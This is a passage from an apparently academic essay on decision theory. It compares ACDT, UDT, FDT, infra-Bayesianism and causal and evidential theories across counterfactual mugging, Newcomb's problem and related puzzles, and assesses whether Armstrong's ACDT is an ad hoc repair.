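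The two rankings can differ when the response to one observation affects what happens after another. Here, the agent's response to tails affects the payment after heads. The updateless agent therefore includes the value of the heads branch, which an agent that updates on tails leaves out.

### What still separates ACDT from UDT

If an ACDT agent uses its prior to evaluate whole policies, in graphs that may include links to copies and predictors, it pays the mugger, as a UDT agent does. But the two agents come to believe in a dependence in different ways. Dai's UDT agent reasons about what programs would do if its own program returned a different output. Armstrong's ACDT agent has a prior over graphs and gives more weight to those that fit its observations.

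This difference can decide what the agent does in a single encounter. A UDT agent with Omega's code and good mathematical intuition can work out that Omega's prediction would match its choice. A policy-based ACDT agent still has to rely on its prior about whether its policy is linked to Omega's prediction. If Omega predicts perfectly when there is a link and ignores the agent's policy otherwise, even an agent with no doubts about the rest of the arrangement should pay only if it gives the link more than a 1% chance.

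Armstrong concludes that ACDT with "the correct priors" is close to several acausal theories. That seems right if the policy-based agent also ignores how the coin landed. Otherwise, no prior over links will make an agent pay once it is certain that the only reward was in the heads branch.

Choosing among policies instead of actions also makes the search much larger. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies. If each observation is a long history, the agent can't examine every policy. Dai says he presents UDT as a brute-force search only for simplicity.

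### Paying when the loss is certain

The obvious objection to UDT is that the agent pays $100 when it knows it will get nothing in return. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes a similar complaint about one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. He accepts that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, but thinks taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more. He considers it a mistake to judge whether a choice is rational by how well people who usually make such choices fare.

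Defenders of paying can answer this objection more easily in Parfit's hitchhiker, because a traveller who would refuse to pay never reaches town if the driver is infallible. This answer doesn't work for counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for money whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it has predicted, so an agent that refuses keeps its $100.

A commenter on Nesov's post argued that the agent should pay because it would want to be someone who pays when asked, and being such a person requires actually paying. If the coin had landed heads and Omega had withheld the money because the agent would have refused, the agent would wish it were someone who paid. Another commenter objected that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, since the coin has already landed. The first commenter's argument gives the agent a reason, before the toss, to become disposed to pay. A causal theorist can accept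 that and still call the payment irrational, just as they can accept a reason to become disposed to one-box and still call one-boxing irrational.

*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article, presents the disagreement as one of dynamic inconsistency, where an agent's choice at one time conflicts with what it would have wanted earlier. CDT and EDT agents refuse the mugger, but they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. They therefore have a reason to change how they make decisions, and the article warns that such self-modification is risky in an AI system. A UDT agent has no such reason here, because it already does what it would have agreed to. This is an advantage of being updateless, but it doesn't show that an agent who knows it has lost the toss should pay.

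The argument for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid after the other result.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |

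An agent that always pays is $9,900 better off than one that always refuses, however the coin lands. Even an ordinary ACDT agent could learn to pay here, because each payment and its reward come in the same round. In Nesov's version, the payer gains on average but loses on the toss that actually happens. The symmetrical version shows that ignoring what one would have done after the other result can lose an agent money, but someone can accept this and still refuse to pay in Nesov's version.

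*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) offers a different defence, that the agent should regard itself as all its copies at once. On this view, its choice affects both the heads world and the tails world, which have equal weight, and it pays $100 so that another version of itself can have $10,000. But Nesov added that the coin may be deterministic and land the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Then there may be hardly anyone in a heads world to receive the money. A UDT agent with the original prior would still pay, but someone who accepts UDT for the sake of other copies has no reason to.

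The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the advice to pay but drops the claim that this advice comes from decision theory. It describes paying as something like cooperating with one's past self, which is a separate consideration that can conflict with getting the best result now. This makes the payment easier to understand, since people also keep promises that leave them worse off. However, Nesov's agent hadn't heard of the arrangement before the toss, so it made no promise. It has to cooperate with a past self that never considered the question but would have wanted it to pay.

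### Which prior to use

Even people who would pay must specify which earlier beliefs they are using. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raises the question of where the two probabilities of 0.5 come from. If the coin is deterministic, the probability of 0.5 reflects the agent's ignorance, since someone with enough information about the toss could have known beforehand that it would land tails.

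Paying is better when $10,000 × h exceeds $100 × (1 − h), where h is the prior probability of heads, so h only has to be above about 1%. But an agent that already knew the coin would land tails when it ranked its policies would refuse to pay, so UDT's recommendation depends on how much the agent knew at that point.

A commenter on Nesov's post invented a second predictor, No-mega, to bring out the problem. No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and asks nobody for anything. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Omega's game. Then the two policies are worth:

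- pay Omega if asked: (1 − p) × $4,950
- refuse: p × $10,000

A UDT agent doesn't always pay the mugger, because paying is better only if p is below about 33%. If the agent thinks the two predictors are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying $2,475.

One reply is that when Omega appears, the agent should become almost certain that it is facing Omega and stop worrying about No-mega. This is sensible for an agent that updates, but a UDT agent's policy for meeting Omega also affects what No-mega would pay, even in worlds where Omega never appears. A commenter who had used a version of this reply withdrew it for that reason.

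Another reply is that the agent could imagine a third predictor, who rewards people who would pay Omega. If the agent has no reason to think No-mega more likely than this third predictor, the two roughly cancel out, and the agent can decide based on the original offer. This reply is reasonable when both predictors are made up, but it does not help an agent that has evidence for one of them. It also makes the agent's decision depend on the probabilities it assigns to predictors it has never met.

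The choice of prior is harder when a calculation replaces the coin. Suppose Omega asks for money if the millionth digit of π is odd and, if it is even, rewards agents that would have paid. An agent that can calculate the digit would have to rank its policies as if it didn't know the answer. Its prior would have to treat some mathematical facts as uncertain, and someone would have to decide which ones. Dai considered uncertainty about mathematics an open problem.

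### Infra-Bayesianism

A commenter on Armstrong's post made the comparison between ACDT and agents that learn their entire model of the world, such as AIXI. The commenter had since developed the idea into one that "wins in counterfactual mugging as well, using quasi-Bayesianism". This was probably Vanessa Kosoy, because quasi-Bayesianism was an early name for her theory of infra-Bayesianism and the commenter presents the idea as their own.

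Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents that can't list every way the world might be. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis, but an infra-Bayesian agent can also treat a set of hypotheses as possible without saying how likely each is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent chooses the policy whose worst result across the hypotheses in the set is best.

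Each hypothesis has two parts: a probability distribution μ over histories, multiplied by a scale factor λ, and a fixed amount b called the offset. If f gives the utility of each history, the value of the hypothesis is

λ × E_μ[f] + b.

At first, λ is 1 and b is 0, so this is ordinary expected utility. When the agent observes something, it keeps the part of the distribution that fits the observation and adds to b whatever the discarded part contributed to the expected utility. A Bayesian update would ignore that contribution, but the infra-Bayesian agent keeps it so that later choices remain consistent with the original ranking. Finally, the agent rescales the whole set.

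### The mugging with an offset

The following calculation applies this update to counterfactual mugging. The agent considers two hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. In the first, Omega predicts that the agent will pay after tails, and in the second, Omega predicts that it will refuse. If the agent acts against the prediction in one hypothesis, the theory assigns that hypothesis an extremely large reward, so it cannot be the worst case. The agent therefore evaluates paying under the first hypothesis and refusing under the second.

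When the coin lands tails, half of each distribution remains. In the first hypothesis, the discarded half contributed 0.5 × $10,000, so the offset is $5,000. In the second it contributed nothing. Before rescaling, the policies are worth:

- pay: $5,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950
- refuse: $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

These are the same figures as before the toss. Rescaling changes both in the same way, so the agent still prefers to pay. Although it has used its observation to discard histories, it makes the same choice as a UDT agent.

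The agent must keep both hypotheses in a single set. If it used a separate set for each policy, with one hypothesis in each, rescaling each set on its own would remove the offset. Paying would again be worth −$100, as it is for a Bayesian who updates.

### An implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) describes a small infra-Bayesian agent built by Manish Aryal and colleagues, who call it the first proof of concept. The agent represents an infinite set of hypotheses by storing only the extreme ones that can determine the worst case, much as a list of corners is enough to describe a polygon. In each round it evaluates a finite list of policies, some of them randomised, draws an action from the best one, and then updates the stored hypotheses.

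In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor reads the probability p with which the agent's policy takes one box. At accuracy α, it predicts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The average reward is therefore 11 − 10α + p × (20α − 11). The best policy is to always take one box if α is above 0.55, and to always take both if α is below 0.55. At 0.55, every policy earns an average of $5.50.

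| Predictor's accuracy | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 55% | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 90% | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $1.00 |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the reward the formula predicts. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied can't settle on one-boxing against a perfect predictor of this kind.

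Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. Without uncertainty about the problem, a policy's worst-case expected reward is the same as its expected reward, so any agent that compared policies by expected reward would do equally well. The experiment confirms that the program evaluates policies correctly, but it doesn't show that an infra-Bayesian agent can discover a link to a predictor from experience, which is what ACDT is meant to do.

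Another experiment tests learning under Knightian uncertainty. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward more often. In risky worlds, that option also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with a prior probability of it. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, the expected reward an agent gives up compared with the best policy for its world.

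The infra-Bayesian agent's caution protects it from a badly mistaken prior but increases its regret when danger is rare. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that always took the option it thought best did equally well if it started with the correct probability, but its median regret was 609.6 if it started by giving risky worlds only a 1% chance. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

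The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and decisions with a finite number of outcomes, and it cannot yet plan over several steps. Aryal and colleagues report that their regret bounds remain linear, so the bounds don't guarantee that the average loss per round will shrink to zero as the agent gains experience. They did not test counterfactual mugging. In their Newcomb experiment, the set of hypotheses could depend on the policy, and the agent did not update that set, so the results don't show whether this agent would keep the offset that it needs in order to pay after tails.

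## Is ACDT a principled theory or an ad hoc fix?

An infra-Bayesian agent updates on every observation by the same rule, and that rule leads it to pay the counterfactual mugger. Armstrong could have made an ACDT agent pay too, by giving it a link for that one problem, but he thought this was too much of a hack. He also called ACDT as a whole "hack-y". Whether that is fair depends on what makes a change to a theory ad hoc.

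### A standard from the philosophy of science

In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846, observers found Neptune close to the predicted place. Le Verrier later tried to explain a drift in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. If he had declared Vulcan invisible, he would have protected Newton's theory with a claim that nobody could check.

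The philosopher Karl Popper objected to changes like positing an invisible Vulcan, which protect a theory from refutation without exposing it to any new test. Imre Lakatos set a stricter standard: a good change predicts something new, at least some of those predictions come true, and the change grows out of the theory's general approach.

Decision theories give advice, so nobody can observe that "take one box" is false. People's judgements about cases have to take the place of observations, and those judgements conflict. The standard can still be turned into four questions:

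1. Does the change have support apart from the cases it repairs?
2. Does one rule settle new cases?
3. Does the theory specify its inputs?
4. Do its terms keep their meaning?

The first two questions come fairly directly from Popper and Lakatos. The third matters because a theory with adjustable inputs can fit any verdict, so no verdict counts against it. The fourth covers repairs by redefinition, which Popper also distrusted. For example, someone can save the claim that all swans are white by refusing to call a black bird a swan.

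A theory that does badly on these questions may still recommend good choices, but its success in familiar cases is then a poor reason to trust it in unfamiliar ones.

### The case against ACDT

Armstrong set out to modify CDT so that it would imitate TDT, FDT and, in some circumstances, UDT. He already knew which answers he wanted in Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and Parfit's hitchhiker, so ACDT's agreement with those answers is weak support for it.

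The procedure also leaves several settings open. An agent may average over its graphs or act on the most probable one, and it may update on its observations before or after it chooses. These settings change what the agent does, so someone who already knows which verdict they want can pick the settings that produce it.

The choice of priors adds still more freedom. Armstrong notes in *ACDT* that with the right priors his agent comes close to several other acausal designs. An agent that gives every acausal link a probability of zero follows CDT. One that starts out certain of a link wherever it sees a correlation behaves much like an EDT agent. If the priors determine this much of the agent's behavior, ACDT is better described as a framework for expressing almost any decision theory than as a theory itself.

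Bayesian statistics has the same freedom, but few people call it ad hoc, because enough evidence leads people with different priors to similar conclusions. The objection is therefore weak for an agent that meets the same predictor hundreds of times, but strong for one-off problems and for acausal trade, where the agent never gets evidence that could correct its priors.

Another difficulty is that Armstrong declines to say what ACDT's acausal links represent. If a link means only that two things vary together, as an arrow from a barometer's needle to a storm would, the agent has no reason to base its actions on it.

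One reply is that CDT was never strictly about causation. According to *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, nearly all of CDT's founders stated it in terms of what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way. Skyrms was the exception, but he accepts a restatement in those terms. Armstrong's link could then mean that box B would be full if the agent took it alone.

Schwarz objects to this reading when he discusses FDT. Suppose box B is empty. In ordinary English, an agent who took only that box would get nothing, however good the predictor was. Schwarz allows a second reading for very reliable predictors, on which the agent would get a million because the predictor would have foreseen the choice. But he finds the first reading much more natural, so a defender of ACDT has to explain why the second should guide action.

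Armstrong concedes a milder fault, that ACDT lacks elegance, but says it is simple to specify and directs attention to how an agent works out the right graph. That seems a fair trade-off, because FDT has a neater formula but someone has to supply its graph.

The commenter who preferred uncertainty about decision theory to uncertainty about causes suggested an algorithm that tries decision theories in turn until one gives good results. The same commenter imagined a predictor who pays $1,000 only to people who believe that 19 + 2 = 20. An algorithm that chose its arithmetic by results would adopt the false sum. ACDT has an advantage here because its agent compares graphs by how well they predict, not by the rewards they lead to. The agent could learn that people who believe the false sum get $1,000 without coming to believe the sum itself.

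### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong admits that drawing extra arrows out of the choice may look "gratuitous and wrong", but answers that cutting all the arrows into it was just as gratuitous. The added arrows partly make up for the cut ones in a form that a CDT agent can use, since it can represent the consequences of its choice but not the causes.

This argument partly succeeds. Cutting is well supported outside decision theory when something acts from outside, like the finger on the barometer or the coin in a randomised trial. Treating an agent's own choice the same way requires the further assumption that the choice is an intervention. Stern and Schwarz both doubt that every choice is, and neither was defending ACDT.

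But a fault in CDT's cut does not by itself support Armstrong's additions. If the cut was the mistake, the simplest remedy would be to keep the arrows, as EDT does. Armstrong's preferred version of ACDT does far more than restore the arrows the agent removed, since it adds possible links to every node.

ACDT offers a reason to cut links and then add some that does not depend on any single case. Under CDT, a choice never bears on anything it does not cause, while under EDT it always bears on whatever it is evidence about. An ACDT agent leaves the matter open and looks for evidence, so in principle it can accept a link to the predictor and reject one to the lesion. This reason is only as good as the agent's way of telling the two links apart.

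Armstrong's second argument is that people learn about causation from experience. He thinks people would have a different idea of what causes what if Newcomb's problem were common. A comment under his post describes a world that works like a film, in which every minor skill a person learns turns out to be useful later. Its inhabitants would probably reason about causes differently than we do.

A causal theorist can accept that causal beliefs are learned, but would add that people also learn to distinguish causes from correlations by experiment. If the agent decides how many boxes to take by flipping a coin the predictor can't foresee, the correlation between the choice and the boxes' contents disappears. Someone in a world full of predictors could run this test and conclude that predictors are common there and causation works as usual. Armstrong's argument therefore needs an account of what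 causal beliefs are about.

### Causation from the agent's standpoint

The philosopher Huw Price defends such a view in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011). He models his modest subjectivism about causation on what David Lewis said about chance. Lewis thought that nothing deserves the name "chance" unless knowing about it could rationally affect how confident someone is. Price thinks causation has a similar tie to rational action.

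Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, distinguish two views of how causation relates to rational choice. Objectivism is the view that it is rational to do A in order to get B because A causes B. Subjectivism is the view that A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A in order to get B. CDT in its usual form assumes objectivism.

Their main example comes from Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, the envelope contains no bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying it. Price and Liu charge him tuppence for each "Click!", which makes the case a Newcomb problem. The envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, so the man seems to waste his tuppence either way. But if his bills used to cost him more than tuppence per envelope on average,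 he ends up richer by paying.

A causal theorist who denies that the word causes the absence of bills has to say what makes something a cause. If she requires causes to come before their effects, Price and Liu ask why a rational agent should respect that requirement when ignoring it reliably leaves the agent better off. If she instead defines causes by what it is rational to do, she can't use the absence of causation to show that paying is irrational, because whether paying is rational is the point in dispute.

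If Price is right, an acausal link that an ACDT agent has good reason to act on is just a causal arrow. The fourth question then has a favourable answer, and Armstrong's remark about a world full of predictors is close to a definition.

Price and Liu also supply a better test for a link than its fit with the data. They ask whether people who acted to get the prize would get it more often. People who would otherwise smoke, but give it up to lower their risk of cancer, are as likely to have the harmful gene as other smokers. They gain nothing by quitting, so their choice has no link to the gene. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, both sides normally agree that people who one-box for the money end up with more of it.

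The test needs a further rule for which group to count in cases like the termite letter. Owners who pay do better than owners who refuse among those who receive the letter, but worse on average among all who hear the rumour.

Lewis replies to arguments from riches that the agent could have done better on each occasion. The man who said "Click!" could have kept quiet, found the same letter and saved tuppence. Price and Liu answer that this claim about what would have happened is itself in dispute, because a one-boxer can say that if he had taken both boxes, the predictor would have left box B empty.

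A causal theorist has a better reply if she relies on experiments instead of the order of events. The man could toss a coin to decide whether to say "Click!". If the bills stay away when he says it and come back when he doesn't, she too should suspect a strange kind of causation. If the pattern vanishes, his word never controlled the bills. Price and Liu could still ask why a coin toss should matter to someone who isn't going to toss one. This is the old question of whether a choice is an intervention, so neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

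Gallow raises a different objection to Price, who argued that foreknowledge should push causal theorists towards subjectivism. Gallow replies that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT. If he is right, oracles and crystal balls give causal theorists no reason to become subjectivists. But his reply doesn't address the case of the man with the envelopes, who has a record of success but no foreknowledge.

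Subjectivism also raises a problem for ACDT. If causal arrows depend on what it is rational to do, the agent must know the rational choice before it can draw its graph, so it can't use the graph to find that choice. Price and Liu have the agent use evidential reasoning instead, corrected where necessary by their test. An ACDT agent that followed them would still draw causal arrows, but only to represent conclusions it had reached in another way.

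### Why ain'cha rich?

One-boxers often defend their choice by pointing to their higher winnings, with the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis gave the usual causal decision theorist's answer in 1981, that the problem rewards irrationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer report a related point from James Joyce, that a two-boxer makes the best of a situation she cannot change.

*Newcomb University*, a satirical dialogue, mocks this kind of answer. A teacher of causal decision theory shows a visitor some electrical outlets. Children, animals and first-year students leave them alone, while experts in avoiding shocks put their fingers in and get shocked. The teacher regards those who stay safe as mostly irrational.

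The joke depends on everyone in the dialogue being free to leave the outlets alone. Newcomb's problem is different, because a two-boxer who finds box B empty never had a million dollars available to take. The argument from higher pay is more convincing if the losers could have walked away, as they could in Armstrong's game.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer also meets this condition. The CDT buyer pays $1 for a box that may hold $3. The seller predicts his choice with 75% accuracy, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average, though he could have kept his money. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no theory can earn the most in every problem, because anyone can invent a problem that pays people for following a rival theory. Their own scheme exploits anyone who predictably buys a box, rather than singling out followers of CDT.

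In Oesterheld and Conitzer's two-day version, the buyer is certain to lose money, because he pays 20 cents on Monday to avoid an offer that he could simply refuse on Tuesday. A Dutch book is a set of deals that guarantees a loss. Dutch book arguments are among the most influential reasons for maximising expected utility, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd for a causal theorist to accept them only until they threaten CDT.

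She might reply that people's views change over time and that CDT is not the only theory affected. In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, EDT agents would pay in advance to bind themselves to one-boxing, then take both boxes once they see the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that some such changes are harmless because something happens in between, such as the agent seeing the contents of the transparent boxes or, in the ordinary Newcomb problem, the predictor making her forecast. But nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer changes his view only because he treats a present choice differently from a future one.

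Another reply is that a CDT agent might be too unpredictable to exploit. But a seller who is right only 51% of the time can still profit by putting $2.02 in each box she fills. The buyer thinks at least one box is worth $1.01 or more, but the one he buys is worth about 99 cents on average. Even tossing a coin would not protect him if the seller could see him do it and then empty both boxes. If the buyer is a deterministic program whose code the seller has read, she can predict it perfectly.

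A causal theorist could also say that such cases are irrelevant to judging a decision theory, just as a car's performance underwater is irrelevant to judging the car. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they have little answer to this. But causal theorists have long used Newcomb's problem to show what is distinctive about CDT, so they can't easily dismiss a case that closely resembles it.

The scheme is a strong argument for changing CDT, but a weaker one for changing it in Armstrong's way. EDT, Spohn's theory and FDT all tell the buyer to keep his money. An ACDT buyer may not. In the reconstruction used earlier, let q be the probability that the agent gives to a graph in which its choice is linked to the seller's forecast. Suppose that in the other graph each box has a 50% chance of being full. Buying a box is then worth

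q × (−$0.25) + (1 − q) × $0.50.

This is negative only when q is above two-thirds, so an agent that starts at even odds buys a box. Each empty box multiplies the odds on the link by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5. After two empty boxes in a row, the agent stops buying, having lost $2. A seller who approached each ACDT agent only once would give it no chance to learn, and would make an average of 25 cents from each, the same as from a CDT buyer.

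In Newcomb's problem, the prize is so large that the agent acts correctly even if it thinks there is only a 0.1% chance of a link. Here the sums are small and similar, so the agent needs good evidence of a link before it acts correctly. This weakness doesn't show up in Armstrong's game or in repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, because the agent has time to learn in both.

### What it means for a theory to perform well

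Sjölander complains that decision theorists say one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. The usual expected values compare acts, and how they are calculated depends on the theory. As a common measure, he proposes the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could get everyone in a population to follow the same theory, perhaps through education.

He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure under two conditions. Agents must have accurate models of whatever their theory requires them to consider, and a theory must affect agents' utility only through their actions. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because the predictor may respond directly to an agent's theory.

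Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises if the population follows CDT instead of EDT. CDT then does better when

Δ < small prize / large prize.

With the usual prizes, EDT earns more than CDT on average only if Δ exceeds a tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, changing a person's theory doesn't change the forecast, so Δ is zero and CDT earns $1,000 more. If she reads brain activity that depends on the person's theory, Δ may be large. At 50 percentage points, EDT earns $499,000 more on average.

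This measure does not favour ACDT over its rivals. Sjölander assumes that theories that recommend the same actions lead to the same forecasts, so every theory that makes everyone one-box gets the same score. A population of ACDT agents that had already learned the link would get the same score as EDT. His result also assumes accurate models from the start, while ACDT is meant for agents that still have to find the right model.

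In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends CDT by asking how a real predictor could work. The simplest method is to sort people into categories and forecast what most people in each category do. In a simplified example, the predictor knows that 80% of philosophy students take both boxes and that 80% of other people take one.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
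| 100 philosophy students (box B empty) | 20 people, $0 each | 80 people, $1,000 each |
| 100 other people (box B full) | 80 people, $1,000,000 each | 20 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Average | $800,000 | $201,000 |

The predictor correctly predicts 80% of the one-boxers and 80% of the two-boxers. One-boxers are much richer on average, but within each category two-boxers get $1,000 more. A philosophy student who takes one box to get rich gets nothing, because her choice does not change her category. Price and Liu's test seems to give the same answer as it did for the gene, so even an evidentialist who adopted it should take both boxes here.

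Neal's version requires that the participant know nothing that would make the prediction about her more or less reliable than predictions about other people. A student who knew how the predictor sorted people could work out that box B was empty, so the case would no longer be a proper Newcomb problem. For someone who doesn't know the categories, EDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor is right only 60% of the time. Nozick had presumed that everyone would take both boxes at that accuracy. Neal suspects that many people would still take one, but thinks they would be wrong.

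Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that on some views of consciousness the simulated person would be conscious too. In that case, someone deciding which boxes to take could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so CDT itself can recommend one-boxing.

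Even a small probability of being the simulation can justify one-boxing, according to a simple calculation that is not Neal's own. Suppose the agent cares about the real participant's winnings and assigns probability s to being the simulation. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated and loses $1,000 if she is real, so it is better when s is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This argument fails if the simulation does not share the real participant's interests.

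Neal and Sjölander agree about predictors who rely on background facts, and both make the answer depend on how the prediction works. Armstrong designed ACDT to avoid that question, since its agent needs only the probabilities. This is a weakness in the case of Neal's categories, because the agent's choice then depends on which data it learns from. An agent that could play many times would find that the contents of box B never changed with its choice, and it would take both boxes. But Neal's participants each play once. An agent that learned from their pooled results would see a strong link between the choice and the contents of box B, and it would take one box unless the records also listed the categories.

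If Neal is right about simulation, some of Armstrong's acausal links are also ordinary causal links, because the agent may be making its choice inside the predictor's model. ACDT would then need less defence in those cases, since a careful causal theorist would include the same links. But the theorist would have to know how the predictor worked, while an ACDT agent could learn the links from results alone.

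### Choosing an act and designing an agent

Sjölander's policy-maker chooses a theory for other people before any predictor examines them. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes an engineer in a similar position, who wants to build an agent that will collect the most utility over its lifetime. She has to consider which offers and threats the agent will receive. Someone who already faces a blackmailer can only choose among the options in front of her, and judged by those options, she does much better by following CDT.

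Schwarz thinks a decision theory should give good results across many kinds of problem, however the agent came to face them. On this test, selfish CDT agents generally beat selfish FDT agents. A commenter objected in 2019 that FDT agents would rarely meet the problems in which they do worse, and would never meet them if predictors were perfect. Schwarz agreed that FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is the right test. He admitted he couldn't prove his own test was more suitable.

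Yudkowsky and Soares try to settle which theory is best by comparing theories only on "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except its behaviour. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist wouldn't call Newcomb's problem fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. Even an engineer choosing which kind of agent to build can't say which theory is best without knowing the agent's surroundings. For example, she would be foolish to build an FDT agent if someone punishes FDT agents by giving them only bad options.

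Some people would like to treat the question of which program to write and the question of what that program should choose as one. An engineer who writes a deterministic program decides what it will do in each situation, and she can't make it one-box for the predictor and two-box afterwards. A program that agreed with her reasons would have no reason to depart from its design. But the causal theorist can still reply that the engineer's decision influences the forecast, while the program may start deliberating only after the forecast has been made.

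Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a version of CDT that tries to combine the two questions, but it looks more ad hoc than Armstrong's repair. An agent who follows it does whatever CDT would have wanted to commit to before the first decision in the problem. He refuses to pay 20 cents on Monday, which avoids the Dutch book, but he still buys a box if the seller makes only the Tuesday offer. The theory also gives too much importance to trivial decisions. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Under the theory, he should take one box, because on Thursday he would have wanted to commit to that. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision comes after the scan, so he should take both.

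An ACDT agent does not consistently choose as its engineer would want or as a strict causal theorist would. Under rule A, which updates on observations before setting the choice, the agent pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, as an engineer would want. But it refuses to pay the counterfactual mugger, although an engineer who built it before the coin toss would want it to pay. A causal theorist who considered only what her act could still bring about would keep her money in both cases.

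One rule connects ACDT's two answers. The agent holds fixed whatever does not depend on its choice, recomputes everything that does, and learns from experience which is which. It therefore recomputes the driver's forecast but holds the coin fixed. Causal theorists already accept the first two parts of this rule, so ACDT's change to their theory looks less ad hoc than Armstrong's own description suggests. But he never stated the rule, and an ACDT agent that updated in the other order would break it.

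### The four questions applied

Spohn's theory has the clearest independent support. People's decisions cause their acts, and his method of removing a node works on any causal graph. But he makes an exception for the agent's own decision. He also needs the agent to have made up their mind before the forecast. Neal objects that this requirement conflicts with common sense, since people can reconsider and reach a different conclusion.

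FDT's central idea also has a basis outside decision problems, because two devices that compute the same function must give the same answer. But the theory has no account of logical counterfactuals and no rule for when two computations share a node, so it often can't settle a new case until someone has drawn the graph. Its language is also a problem. When an FDT agent considers refusing a blackmailer, much of the value she assigns to refusing comes from situations in which no one threatens her and she refuses nothing. Schwarz points out that "if she refused" can't have its usual meaning here, and advises Yudkowsky and Soares to speak only of what the decision function recommends.

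UDT has the most uniform rule: rank complete policies by the agent's original beliefs. Wanting to act as one would have planned is a reason to favor it, and it does not assume that the dependencies it uses are causal. But it does not specify which prior to use or how to assign probabilities to outputs the program does not produce.

| | Support apart from the repaired cases | One rule for new cases | Inputs specified | Terms keep their meaning |
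|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDT | Some: evidence decides which links to keep | Only after someone fixes how the agent weighs graphs and treats observations | No: the priors over links are open | Only if causation depends on the agent's standpoint |
| Spohn's theory | Yes: decisions cause acts | Mostly, with an exception for the agent's own decision | Yes, if the agent knows when she decided and every relevant common cause | Disputed for shadow arrows |
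| FDT | Yes: the same function gives the same output | Only after someone draws the graph | No: logical counterfactuals are missing | Not for "if she did this" |
| UDT | Yes: consistency with earlier plans | Yes, once it has a prior | No: the prior and the probabilities for other outputs are open | Yes |
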